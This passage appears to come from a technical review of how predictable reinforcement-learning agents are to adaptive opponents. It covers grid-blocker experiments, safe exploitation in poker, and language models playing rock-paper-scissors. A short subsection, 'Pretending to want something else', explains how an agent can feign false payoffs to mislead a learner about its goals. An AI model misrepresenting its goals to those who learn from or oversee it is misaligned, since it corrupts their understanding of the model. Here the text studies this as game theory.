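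P is again 1 for success and −1 for failure, and A is surrogate accuracy. The weight λ now runs from −1 to 1. A positive λ rewards accuracy and a negative λ penalises it, whereas in SAD-RL a positive λ penalised it. At λ = 0, only task success counts. There is no longer a bonus for speed.

With λ = −0.5, an agent that reaches the goal while the surrogate predicts 47 percent of its moves receives a reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × (−0.06) = 0.53. If the surrogate predicts 80 percent, the reward falls to 0.20. If the agent fails and the surrogate predicts 47 percent, the reward is −0.47.

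With λ at −0.5 or 0.5, no change in prediction accuracy can make the reward for failing higher than the reward for succeeding. With λ at −0.8 or 0.8, reaching the goal raises the reward by only 0.4, the same effect as a change of 25 percentage points in accuracy. The agent can therefore get a higher reward by failing if this makes it sufficiently hard or easy to predict. With λ at −1 or 1, success at the task does not affect the reward.

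#### The agent and its opponents

The grid has ten squares on each side, and both the start and the goal are random. The agent's observation consists of 13 numbers:

- its distances from the four edges
- its horizontal, vertical and total distance from the goal
- the share of its 100 steps that it has used
- the density of obstacles nearby
- four yes-or-no values for whether the way up, down, left or right is blocked

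The researchers trained 35 agents, using five random seeds for each of seven values of λ. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so repeating a run with different seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. Each agent trained for 750 episodes. During training, a blocker already used a surrogate to choose where to put obstacles, and it refitted the surrogate periodically.

Each trained agent then acted greedily for 1,000 episodes against a new blocker, which used the four-step attack described earlier and refitted its surrogate every ten episodes. The blocker started with no data and kept what it learned from one episode to the next.

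#### Results

The first table covers the last 100 training episodes. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across the five runs.

| λ | Success in training (%) | Surrogate accuracy in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 56.6 ± 21.9 | 41.9 ± 3.2 |
| −0.8 | 94.0 ± 1.6 | 42.8 ± 1.1 |
| −0.5 | 97.8 ± 1.6 | 46.8 ± 1.3 |
| 0 | 98.8 ± 1.3 | 46.2 ± 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 98.2 ± 0.8 | 45.6 ± 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 45.0 ± 11.0 | 45.5 ± 5.9 |
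| 1.0 | 6.6 ± 3.6 | 45.5 ± 7.4 |

The second covers the last 100 test episodes, when the blocker had been learning for 900.

| λ | Success against the adaptive blocker (%) | Surrogate accuracy in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 12.6 ± 6.5 | 77.0 ± 6.7 |
| −0.8 | 21.2 ± 4.9 | 76.9 ± 11.0 |
| −0.5 | 27.8 ± 8.9 | 70.3 ± 12.4 |
| 0 | 18.0 ± 6.2 | 80.6 ± 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 24.2 ± 9.1 | 72.7 ± 10.9 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 ± 4.6 | 78.3 ± 9.6 |
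| 1.0 | 0.8 ± 1.1 | 83.9 ± 12.2 |

The ordinary agent, with λ = 0, reached its goal in 98.8 percent of training episodes but only 18.0 percent of episodes against the adaptive blocker. Meanwhile, surrogate accuracy rose from 46.2 to 80.6 percent. The best agents, with λ = −0.5, reached the goal in 27.8 percent of test episodes. Agents with λ = 1 almost never succeeded.

A success rate of 18 percent is about what an agent would achieve if it reached the goal only on the shortest trips. If the start and goal are equally likely to be any two squares on the grid, the goal is at most three moves away in about 19 percent of episodes.

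### More obstacles or better aim?

The ordinary agent's fall of about 81 points is far too large to be chance, but the blocker's predictions may not explain all of it. In the general description of the grid, the blocker has a 15 percent chance of placing an obstacle at each step, but in the description of the test blocker, it tries at every step. If the 15 percent limit applied only in training, the agent faced many more obstacles in the test, whether or not the blocker placed them well.

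On an empty grid, the average trip between two random squares takes about seven moves. With a 15 percent chance of a new obstacle at each step, the agent would meet about one on such a trip, compared with up to seven if the blocker tried at every step. In an episode that lasted all 100 steps, the blocker would place about 15 obstacles at the 15 percent rate. If it tried at every step, it could make 100 attempts on a 100-square grid, though the rules would reject some of them.

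In an appendix, Shymanski and Sen describe a follow-up experiment with a matched obstacle probability, presumably the same in training and testing. They trained agents for 1,000 episodes at nine values of λ, with three seeds each, and repeated this with surrogate trees of depth two, four and eight. At all three depths, moderate values of λ again gave the best results. A mismatch in the number of obstacles is therefore less likely to explain the pattern across λ.

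The follow-up does not show how much of the drop in the ordinary agent's success rate came from the blocker's better predictions. The paper presents the results as a graph, without a table of success rates, and does not state the obstacle probability. Testing the agent against a blocker that placed just as many obstacles, but in random directions, would settle the question. For example, if the ordinary agent reached its goal 18 percent of the time against the learning blocker and 80 percent against the random one, prediction would account for most of the drop. If it reached its goal only 25 percent of the time against the random blocker, the number of obstacles would account for most of the drop.

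The paper also has no test without a blocker, so it does not give the exact loss from blocking. For the ordinary agent, the uncertainty is small. It succeeded 98.8 percent of the time with some obstacles present, and its success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so its loss is probably between 81 and 82 percentage points.

For the other agents, a small fall can be misleading. Agents with λ = 1 lost the least of all between training and testing, only 5.8 points, because they rarely reached the goal even in training.

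### Did training against a surrogate help?

Under the adaptive blocker, agents with λ = −0.5 succeeded 9.8 percentage points more often than ordinary agents (λ = 0). This difference is uncertain because each setting had only five runs. Welch's t-test, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −2 to 21 points, which includes zero. This setting also performed best of the six alternatives to λ = 0, and selecting the best of several uncertain results tends to overstate the improvement.

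Shymanski and Sen acknowledge that the ranges overlap but report that the trend was consistent across seeds. The follow-up experiment is further evidence that moderate values do better. Together, the results make a modest benefit plausible, though its size is very uncertain.

The advantage at λ = −0.8, close to the weight that looked best in the first grid, was only 3.2 points. The two weights are not strictly comparable, because SAD-RL's reward also depends on speed and is zero for a failed trip. Still, the result does little to support the earlier expectation that agents trained to be hard to predict would do much better against an opponent that keeps learning.

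It is also unclear whether λ controls predictability as SARL intends. Agents with λ = 0.5 were rewarded for being predictable, yet the test surrogate predicted their actions less accurately (72.7 percent) than those of ordinary agents (80.6 percent). In training, agents with λ = −0.5, which were penalized for being predictable, were slightly easier to predict than agents with λ = 0.5. Surrogate accuracy in training was clearly lower only at λ = −0.8 and −1. Shymanski and Sen suggest that random exploration and changing Q-values hid the effects of λ until training ended.

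If moderate rewards and moderate penalties both help, they may do so for the same reason. The surrogate's accuracy varies between episodes for reasons the agent cannot control, so either sign of λ adds noise to the reward. This noise might lead to less regular policies. One could test this explanation by training another group of agents without a surrogate and adding random noise of the same size to their rewards.

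Shymanski and Sen explain the penalised agents differently, proposing that a penalty pushes an agent towards choices that depend on several features at once, which a tree of depth four cannot represent well. An ordinary agent might mostly go right whenever the goal is to the right, a rule that a tree can capture with one test. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the agents with λ = 0.5.

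#### The extreme settings

The collapse at λ = 1 is weak evidence that transparency is dangerous, because these agents received no reward for reaching the goal. Shymanski and Sen attribute part of the collapse to this missing task reward, and they do not recommend using λ = 1 or −1.

The missing task reward cannot explain why agents at λ = −1 reached the goal in 56.6 percent of training episodes and those at λ = 1 in only 6.6 percent, but discounting might. At the surrogate accuracies measured in training, the average reward was about +0.16 for λ = −1 and −0.09 for λ = 1. If the agent receives this reward at the end of the episode, as in SAD-RL, discounting favors collecting a gain early and putting off a loss. Reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode early, so agents at λ = −1 would learn to seek it and agents at λ = 1 would learn to avoid it.

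The paper also reports an entropy for one agent at each value of λ. The program calculated it by converting the agent's Q-values into probabilities, with higher values giving higher probabilities. The entropy was 1.08 for the ordinary agent and 1.37 for the agent with λ = 1, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely actions. Shymanski and Sen take this as a sign that highly transparent agents may act very randomly. However, all the agents acted greedily in the test, so none chose at random. The high entropy more likely means that the agent assigned similar values to its actions, as one would expect without a task reward.

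### What surrogate accuracy measures here

Shymanski and Sen conclude that surrogate accuracy alone does not fully measure vulnerability. In their tests, similar increases in accuracy sometimes came with a sharp drop in the agent's success and sometimes with hardly any. They suggest that it matters whether the surrogate predicts correctly where a wrong move does serious harm, such as at a bottleneck near the goal, but they did not measure accuracy separately in such places. Their suggestion is consistent with the damage formula above, in which a correct prediction does little harm if the agent has another good move.

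*ReShap* (2026) supports the general point with a different test, which replaced trained game-playing policies with simpler surrogates and compared the scores. In a game about landing a spacecraft, a decision tree agreed with a deep Q-network in 78 percent of states but earned only 46 percent of the network's return. Logistic regression agreed in 73 percent of states and earned 198 percent. The less accurate surrogate played far better, probably because its disagreements came in less important states or even improved on the network's choices. The test measured how well a surrogate can play in the agent's place, not how well it can guide a blocker.

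Across the seven SARL settings, however, those with higher average accuracy generally had lower average success. The rank correlation was about −0.89, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. The main exception is the ordinary agent, which was easier to predict than the agents with λ = −1 and λ = 0.8 but succeeded more often, probably because it had learned to navigate better. The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only seven averages and results varied widely between runs.

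#### Stuck agents are easier to predict

Even a strong correlation would not show that better prediction caused the failures, because failing can also make an agent easier to predict. An agent trapped behind obstacles may keep trying the same move, which a surrogate can learn quickly. In an extreme case from *ReShap*, one policy for the game Ms. Pac-Man repeated a single action throughout, so every surrogate matched it. *ReShap* treats that comparison as uninformative.

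The effect could be large on the grid. Suppose a surrogate correctly predicts 50 percent of an agent's moves while the agent is travelling and 90 percent while it is stuck. If the agent travels for 50 steps and is then stuck for 50, the surrogate's accuracy is 70 percent. If the agent travels for 10 steps and is then stuck for 90, accuracy is 86 percent, even though the surrogate is no better at predicting a travelling agent.

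Failed episodes also supply most of the blocker's data. A failure lasts 100 steps, while many successful trips take fewer than ten. The ordinary agent succeeds 18 percent of the time, so about eight of every ten episodes fail, producing more than 800 steps. The blocker refits using only the latest 500 steps, which may come almost entirely from the last five or six failures. The surrogate would then learn mainly how the agent behaves in failed episodes, and might be worse at predicting its first few moves from a new starting square.

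The rise in accuracy from 46.2 to 80.6 percent therefore has several possible causes. In training, the ordinary agent still made some exploratory moves, and most of its episodes were short because it nearly always arrived. In the test, it stopped exploring and spent most of its time in failed episodes, and the blocker collected new data on a policy that no longer changed. Shymanski and Sen note that they had no baseline showing how much accuracy would rise against an arbitrary or random policy under the same procedure.

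Measuring the blocker's prediction accuracy separately for when the agent is travelling and when it is stuck would help distinguish these causes. So would measuring accuracy over the first ten steps of each episode, before many obstacles are in place.

### Does the agent see the obstacle first?

Neither paper makes clear whether the agent sees a new obstacle before it moves. Whether it does affects both how much randomness would help the agent and what the surrogate's accuracy means.

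If the agent moves without seeing the obstacle, surrogate accuracy is closely related to how often the blocks succeed.

If the agent sees the obstacle before choosing its move, the blocker has predicted that move from the situation before the obstacle appeared. A surrogate could then correctly predict 80 percent of the recorded moves even though the agent hardly ever tried to enter the square the blocker had just closed.

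Shymanski and colleagues released the simulation code for SAD-RL, so readers can check the order of events in their grid, although the later blocker may follow a different order. For SARL, it would be useful to measure the share of the agent's moves that end in a collision with an obstacle placed on the same step. If this share is close to the surrogate's accuracy, the blocker is stopping the moves it predicts, but if it is close to zero, the agent is seeing the obstacles in time and failing for some other reason.

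## Exploiting a predictable player without becoming exploitable

A blocker that always acts on its surrogate's predictions is predictable too. An agent that works out what the blocker expects can move somewhere else. Most research on this problem concerns poker and rock-paper-scissors, but the same reasoning applies to movement on grids.

If the opponent again plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, a player who always plays paper earns 0.25 points per round on average. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the player loses 1 point per round. Playing paper therefore has a positive expected score only if the chance that the opponent has switched is below 20 percent, since at 20 percent the expected gain (0.8 × 0.25) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 1).

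The model can also be wrong from the start. If a player chooses each of three moves with probability one third, there is about a 28 percent chance that some move will come up at least ten times in 20 rounds. An observer might mistake this for a habit and take a risk to exploit it, for no gain.

To limit the risk, the player could play paper with probability w and otherwise choose evenly among the three moves. On average, this earns 0.25w per round and risks a loss of up to w, so halving the risk also halves the gain. A better mixture shifts probability from scissors, the worst reply to this opponent, to paper and keeps the probability of rock unchanged.

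| Rock, paper, scissors | Gain if the model is right | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 (w = 1/3) | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The third strategy earns twice as much as the second for the same risk. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its worst-case result is at most ε below the value of the game. The third strategy is the best 1/3-safe reply to this opponent.

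### Why best responses are brittle

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured how badly a best response can do when its model of the opponent is wrong. They used two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. For each of seven poker programs, they recorded up to several million hands, counted how often the program took each action in each situation of a simplified game, and computed the best response to those frequencies. They scored play in millibets, or thousandths of a small bet. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

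The best response to a program called A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand against A60 but lost to all seven other programs it faced. A60 was a very weak player, yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to it.

A best response is brittle because it takes whichever action scores highest against its model of the opponent, even if the advantage is tiny and the action would be disastrous against anyone else. A blocker that always closes the predicted square, however uncertain the prediction, is brittle in the same way.

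### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues' remedy was to assume that the model is right only part of the time. A restricted Nash response is a strategy x that solves

max over x of [ p · u(x, m) + (1 − p) · min over y of u(x, y) ]

Here m is the model of the opponent, y is any strategy the opponent could use, u is the player's average score, and p is the player's confidence in the model. The player can find its strategy x by solving a modified game that starts with a hidden, weighted coin toss, which forces the opponent to follow the model with probability p and otherwise lets it play as it likes. At p = 0 the solution is a minimax strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

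In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution is to choose evenly among the three moves when p is below 2/3. When p is between 2/3 and 8/9, the solution is to play rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. Above 8/9, it is to always play paper. Even a fairly confident player should therefore take no risk in this game, because the opponent's habit is too slight to justify it.

Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy can earn more against the model than a restricted Nash response without being more exploitable. They tested the response in poker, choosing p for each opponent so that it could lose at most about 100 millibets per hand. The table shows winnings in millibets per hand for four of the seven targets. The averages cover all eight opponents, including the target.

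| Target | Best response: against target | Best response: average | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |

The restricted responses won much less from the two weakest programs, A60 and A80, but no longer lost heavily to the others. The restricted response even did slightly better than the best response against S1239, perhaps because it relied less on accidental features of the recorded hands.

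A near-equilibrium program that did not try to exploit its opponents averaged 56, and only four of the seven restricted responses did better. Restricted responses are most useful when the player knows roughly whom it is facing. Johanson and colleagues also built a program that switched among four of these responses based on its results so far. Against two opponents for which it had no model, it won more than the near-equilibrium program, while a similar program that switched among best responses did poorly.

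### Trusting the model only where there are data

Using a single value of p treats every part of the model as equally reliable. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) reports that this caused problems when the model was built from limited observations of an overly aggressive poker program. With fewer than 100,000 recorded games, raising p made the restricted response both easier to exploit and less profitable than an equilibrium strategy. Records of the program playing against itself were useless because they left out situations that the program avoided. In those situations, the model defaulted to predicting that the program would call, meaning match the other player's bet.

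A data-biased response gives each situation I its own confidence, P(I). In the modified game, the opponent's probability of taking action a becomes

P(I) · m(I, a) + (1 − P(I)) · y(I, a)

where m is the model and y is the opponent's free choice. The player then solves this game as before. One of the rules that Johanson and Bowling tested sets P(I) to n/(n + 1) times an overall maximum, where n is the number of times the player has seen the opponent act in that situation. With a maximum of 1, confidence is zero before any observation, 50 percent after one and 90 percent after nine. Where there are no data, the player prepares for the worst.

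Rules that built up confidence in the model over several observations did not overfit, even when the maximum confidence was 1. With only 100 recorded games they were still profitable, but they gained very little over an equilibrium strategy. A rule that gave the model full confidence after a single observation did overfit.

For a blocker, n could be the number of times the agent has moved from a similar square with similar obstacles. The blocker would then rely heavily on the surrogate along the agent's usual routes, but very little on a detour the agent has taken only twice. Johanson and Bowling got their best data from a program that never folded and otherwise called or raised at random, which drew the opponent into many different situations. A blocker could similarly place obstacles at random at the start of a contest to see how the agent moves in a wide range of situations.

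### Checking a strategy before using it

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) combine these methods with a direct check on risk. Their program plays repeated hands of Leduc poker and changes its strategy only between hands.

1. It groups similar situations and counts the opponent's actions in each group. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when a confidence interval lies clearly outside the equilibrium range. The interval is designed to stay valid however often the program checks it.
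2. It builds a cautious model from the end of each interval nearest to equilibrium, which is the smallest deviation that fits the data.
3. It computes a data-biased response to this model at several levels of confidence.
4. It calculates exactly how much each candidate strategy could lose to a perfect opponent, and uses only a candidate that stays within a budget of 0.15 chips per hand.

Since the last step doesn't use the model, a wrong model can reduce the program's winnings but cannot raise its average loss above the budget. The table shows results against 24 opponents, with gains measured in chips per hand over the last fifth of 800 hands.

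| Method | Average gain | Largest possible loss of any strategy used |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Data-biased response with fixed confidence of 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

As in rock-paper-scissors, mixing a best response with equilibrium play takes more risk than necessary for a given gain. It won slightly more than Li and Huang's method but risked nearly 14 times as much. The fixed data-biased response did almost as well as their method and happened to stay within the budget, but nothing in it enforces that limit. In a smaller test, it exceeded the budget by 65 percent at a confidence of 0.7.

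Li and Huang also tested their program against an opponent that set a trap by playing with an obvious weakness, then switching to the best response to whatever the program was doing. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand with the budget. Without a budget, it lost an average of 1.25 chips per hand, and as much as 3.24 on single hands.

Playing this safely gives up most of the possible winnings. The method earned about 18 percent of what a player who knew each opponent's strategy could have earned. It was also slow to detect small habits. Confirming that an action's frequency is 28 percent instead of 10 percent takes around 1,000 observations, and 800 hands supplied only tens of observations for each group of situations. Against 12 opponents whose play deviated slightly everywhere, the program began to exploit one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. A blocker this careful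 would need to observe many trips before it began to exploit a slightly predictable agent.

Exact worst-case calculations are possible only in small games. For much larger games, *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) presents a method that computes restricted responses by looking only a limited number of moves ahead. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) continues this work.

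### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, studied a stricter standard, under which a safe player must earn at least the value of the game on average over a whole match, whatever the opponent does. The player can still exploit mistakes if its earlier gains cover what it risks. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe how one such method works.

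The player keeps a credit, k, that starts at zero. Before each round it computes a best response to its model of the opponent and checks how far that response could fall below the value of the game. If the shortfall is no more than k, it plays the best response. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy. After the round it adds to k the average score of its chosen strategy against the opponent's observed action, minus the value of the game. Using the average keeps luck out of the calculation. If a player chooses evenly among rock, paper and scissors and happens to beat rock with paper, k doesn't change.

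A player can earn its first credit only from a gift, which an opponent makes by playing a strategy that is not a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies. Gifts are impossible in plain rock-paper-scissors, because the only equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with equal probability, and every reply to it scores zero on average. The credit therefore stays at zero, and a strictly safe player can never exploit even an opponent who always plays rock.

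The same is true of the one-step blocking game in which way A is worth 3 to the agent and way B is worth 1. A blocker playing its minimax strategy concedes 0.75 points on average whichever way the agent goes, so an agent that always takes A makes no gift. But suppose the agent can also waste a turn, for example by walking into the edge of the grid. If it does this once, it scores 0 and the blocker gains 0.75 of credit. If the blocker then always closes A, the agent can get at most 1 per round, by taking B, which reduces the credit by 0.25. A single wasted turn therefore gives the blocker enough credit to close A for three rounds, even if the agent switches to B. If the agent keeps taking A instead, the credit grows by 0.75 each round.

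Closing B is much riskier for the blocker than closing A. If the blocker closes B and the agent takes A, the agent gets 3, which is 2.25 more than the blocker had to allow. An agent that wants to set a trap should therefore appear to favour B, the less valuable route.

Accepting even a tiny loss changes the result for games without gifts. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player is willing to lose 0.01 points on average over a whole match, so its credit starts at 0.01. Each round, it shifts a quarter of its credit from the probability of scissors to the probability of paper. Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, the credit grows by 50 percent after each rock and shrinks by 25 percent after anything else, which typically compounds to growth of about 6 percent per round. After about 60 rounds, the credit would typically reach one third, enough for the player to risk the strategy that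 plays paper two thirds of the time.

McCracken and Bowling's method works similarly, adding a small allowance to the credit every round. The allowance shrinks over time, so its average per round approaches zero. If it is 1/t in round t, the player risks about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, an average of 0.0075 per round. Jeary and Turrini point out that this guarantees safety only in the limit of an endless match.

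In large games, players rarely know an exact equilibrium strategy. Jeary and Turrini therefore use the worst-case result of the player's ordinary strategy as the baseline instead of the value of the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) makes a similar change, on the grounds that the usual standard is too strict for players whose ordinary strategies are already exploitable. This approach would also suit a grid blocker, since nobody is likely to have computed its minimax strategy.

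### Exploiting a learning rule

A player that keeps learning can be predictable even if its actions change constantly, because an opponent may be able to predict how it will learn. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) gives a simple case, in which the learner always plays the best response to its opponent's previous action. In a game with n actions, the opponent can try each action once, record the learner's replies, and win every round from round n + 2 onwards (the fifth round in rock-paper-scissors), without seeing the scores. A blocker that always closes the direction the agent took last time has the same weakness, and an agent with two good directions can beat it by alternating.

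A blocker with a longer memory can still be exploited. Suppose a blocker in the one-step game always closes whichever way the agent took more often in the last 500 rounds. An agent that keeps the same record can predict which way will be closed and take the other. When the balance tips, both switch. In the long run, the agent takes each way about half the time and always gets through, even though the blocker constantly refits its predictions to accurate data. The agent averages 2 points per round, whereas the blocker could have held it to 0.75.

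A real agent would have to infer the blocker's rule from where the obstacles appear, which may be easier if the rule changes slowly. Shymanski and Sen's blocker refits its decision tree every ten episodes, so an agent that found a route the tree mispredicted could use it until the next refit. Their agents could not do this because they had stopped learning before the test. The blocker could therefore rely on its tree without being exploited, and its results may overstate how well it would do against an agent that adapts.

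Randomised learning rules such as Hedge are much safer, because low regret protects a learner in a zero-sum game even if its opponent knows the rule. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) gives an example based on matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick one of two sides, and one wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. In this example, one kind of extra gain against the learner can grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so over 10,000 rounds it is at most on the order of 0.01 per round.

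The protection is weaker when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show that, under mild assumptions, an informed player can always get at least as much from playing against a learner as it would as the leader in a Stackelberg game. In that game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and plays a best response.

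If the learner has only two actions, the informed player can get no more than this. With more than two, the informed player can sometimes get more from a mean-based learner, such as Hedge, which favours the actions that would have done best so far. A learner can prevent this by also having no swap regret, meaning that it could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another, such as closing C every time instead of A. However, *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows that finding the best way to play against a learner can be computationally intractable.

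#### Pretending to want something else

An agent can also mislead an opponent that is trying to learn its goals. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies a leader that works out the follower's payoffs from the follower's responses. The follower can respond as if its payoffs were different, which leads the leader to commit to the wrong strategy. The paper shows that in a range of settings the follower can always compute false payoffs that are optimal or nearly so.

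Suppose the blocker in the one-step game doesn't know what A and B are worth to the agent, and the agent acts as if A were worth 1 and B were worth 3, the reverse of the truth. If the blocker believes this, it closes A only a quarter of the time. The agent can then always take A and earn 2.25 points per round on average, three times the value of the true game. These choices don't reveal the deception, because an agent that really had the false payoffs would average 0.75 from either A or B against this blocker, so it might also always take A.

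The deception can fail if the blocker sees the agent's actual scores. A blocker on a grid can usually see whether the agent reaches its goal and how quickly.

### How predictable people are

People are poor at choosing at random, and simple machines could exploit this as early as the 1950s. In 1953, the information theorist Claude Shannon wrote a memo about a machine that guessed which way a person would move a lever. The machine won a point for a correct guess, and the person won a point for an incorrect one. According to Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine looked for patterns in the person's choices and remembered any it found. David Hagelbarger built a more complicated machine for the same kind of game. Shannon's simpler machine is commonly said to have been the better player, a claim that Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) set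 out to test in *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines*.

People can also find such patterns in each other. In *Adaptive Reasoning in Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Brockbank and Vul had 116 people play 300 rounds in fixed pairs. Their related paper *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* reports strong evidence that players exploited their opponents.

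These patterns may not show up in how often a player chooses each move. Someone who repeats rock, paper, scissors plays each move a third of the time, yet an opponent who notices the order can win every round. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) points out that a model based on frequency counts assumes the opponent makes an independent random choice each time. It also warns that a deceptive opponent can exploit a player who just responds to these counts, and suggests keeping to an equilibrium strategy until the opponent shows a clear weakness.

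Even programs written for rock-paper-scissors contests have patterns. In *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, an amateur programmer reports winning about 60 to 65 percent of matches against other people's programs, while the best programs won closer to 80 percent. No program could win this often against opponents that all chose evenly at random.

### Language models

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model could therefore in principle play a mixed strategy. But it would have to give the moves the right probabilities, and training often concentrates the probability on one answer.

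*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested this in 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities before each round and played the move most likely to win, which is equivalent to having a perfect surrogate. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, played less predictably than aligned models, which have had further training to be helpful and follow instructions. In some rounds, every aligned model was more deterministic than the base models ever were.

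If a model plays rock with 90 percent probability, an opponent that plays paper scores between 0.8 and 0.9 points on average in that round, depending on how the model divides the remaining 10 percent. An opponent that can see only past moves would gain less, because it has to estimate the probabilities.

Instructions and context can change how well a model mixes. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gave language models an asymmetric version of matching pennies, in which some wins are worth more than others, as in the one-step blocking game. In a nearly identical game with a different description, the models were much less likely to look for the game-theoretic solution. Instead, they tried to guess what the other player would think, and their choices varied erratically as the payoffs changed. An agent reasoning this way may expect the blocker to close A, then realise that the blocker expects this and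 will close B, and so on without end. If a model usually stops at the same step, an opponent can learn which step that is.

*String Seed of Thought* (2025) tested a prompt designed to make a model's choices follow the intended probabilities more closely. The model first writes a random string, then derives its choice from it. In 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, this method helped the model defend itself against a strong opponent. This suggests that some of the predictability comes from how the model picks its move, not from a failure to understand the game. These 2025 results may not apply to the latest models.

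## Testing how exploitable an agent is

An agent can do well against every opponent in a test and still lose badly to one that the test left out. Exploitability therefore depends on the agent's result against the worst possible opponent. For a policy x, it is

exploitability(x) = V − min over y of u(x, y)

Here V is the minimax value, u is the agent's average score, and y is any strategy the opponent could use.

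In the one-step game where way A is worth 3 points and way B is worth 1, V is 0.75. Suppose an agent takes A 40 percent of the time. It averages 0.6 points against a blocker that always closes A and 1.2 against one that always closes B. Closing A is the best response, so the agent's exploitability is 0.75 − 0.6, or 0.15. An agent that takes A only 10 percent of the time averages 0.9 points if the blocker always closes A and 0.3 if it always closes B. The best response is then to close B, and the exploitability is 0.75 − 0.3, or 0.45.

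Testers often don't know V, but Timbers and colleagues explain that they don't need it when the test covers a policy for each side. Suppose the 40 percent agent plays a blocker that closes each way half the time. The agent's best response to this blocker is to always take A, which earns 1.5, and the blocker's best response to this agent holds it to 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from 1.5 gives 0.9, which is the sum of the two players' shortfalls, 0.15 for the agent and 0.75 for the blocker. Papers often report this sum as NashConv, or half of it as the exploitability of the pair.

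### What researchers can calculate exactly

Once a tester freezes the agent's policy, finding the best response is an ordinary single-player problem. In a small game, a program can work backwards from the end to find the opponent's best action in every situation. This takes about 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, according to Timbers and colleagues. Li and Huang's 2026 program used this kind of exact calculation to check its strategies before playing them.

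The work grows with the number of decision points. Two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹⁴, which Timbers and colleagues consider barely feasible. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that the program Cepheus essentially solved this game in 2015, using more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. The no-limit version, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. Even for Go on a nine-by-nine board, the best available values are estimates. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the evaluations of some variations changed considerably between the 2024 edition of its computer-generated opening books and the new one.

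Whether an exact test is practical on a grid depends on whether obstacles stay in place. If they vanish after each step, a ten-by-ten grid with 100 possible goals and 100 time steps has only about a million situations. If they stay, each square can be open or closed, which allows about 10³⁰ layouts, too many for an exact test. But a five-by-five grid with at most three obstacles has only 2,626 layouts, so a program could calculate the best response exactly.

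### Training a challenger

In larger games, researchers can train a challenger against the frozen policy, as Littman did in grid soccer. The challenger cannot do more harm than the best response, so its result gives a lower bound on exploitability. Littman's better minimax-Q policy won 37.5 percent of its games against its challenger, while an optimal policy would have won half. Apart from sampling error, the exploitability of Littman's policy was therefore at least 12.5 percentage points.

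Even if V is unknown, the result gives an upper bound on the success rate the agent can guarantee. For example, if the agent reaches its goal in 25 percent of trips against a challenger, it cannot guarantee a success rate above 25 percent.

If the challenger finds no weakness, there may be none, or the challenger may have learned badly. Timbers and colleagues encountered this problem with approximate best response, their method for training challengers. It combines a neural network with a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game before each move. When the search reaches the other player's turn, it uses that player's real policy. In card games, it also uses this policy to infer the player's likely hands.

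They tested the method on players whose exploitability was already known. In Leduc poker, a challenger with a neural network found 86 percent of the exploitability of a player that acted at random, and 93 percent for a player trained by reinforcement learning. In a version of no-limit Hold'em with four betting options, it found 99 percent for the random player but only 69 percent for one that always calls, even though always calling is a very simple strategy.

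In chess, the challenger learned to exploit an early version of an AlphaZero-style program, but not versions with at least twice as much training. Those versions could still be beaten, since the program never got past level 5 of the chess engine Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues think the challenger failed because it never won at first, so it had no wins to learn from. A blocker that starts with random obstacles against a strong agent could have the same problem.

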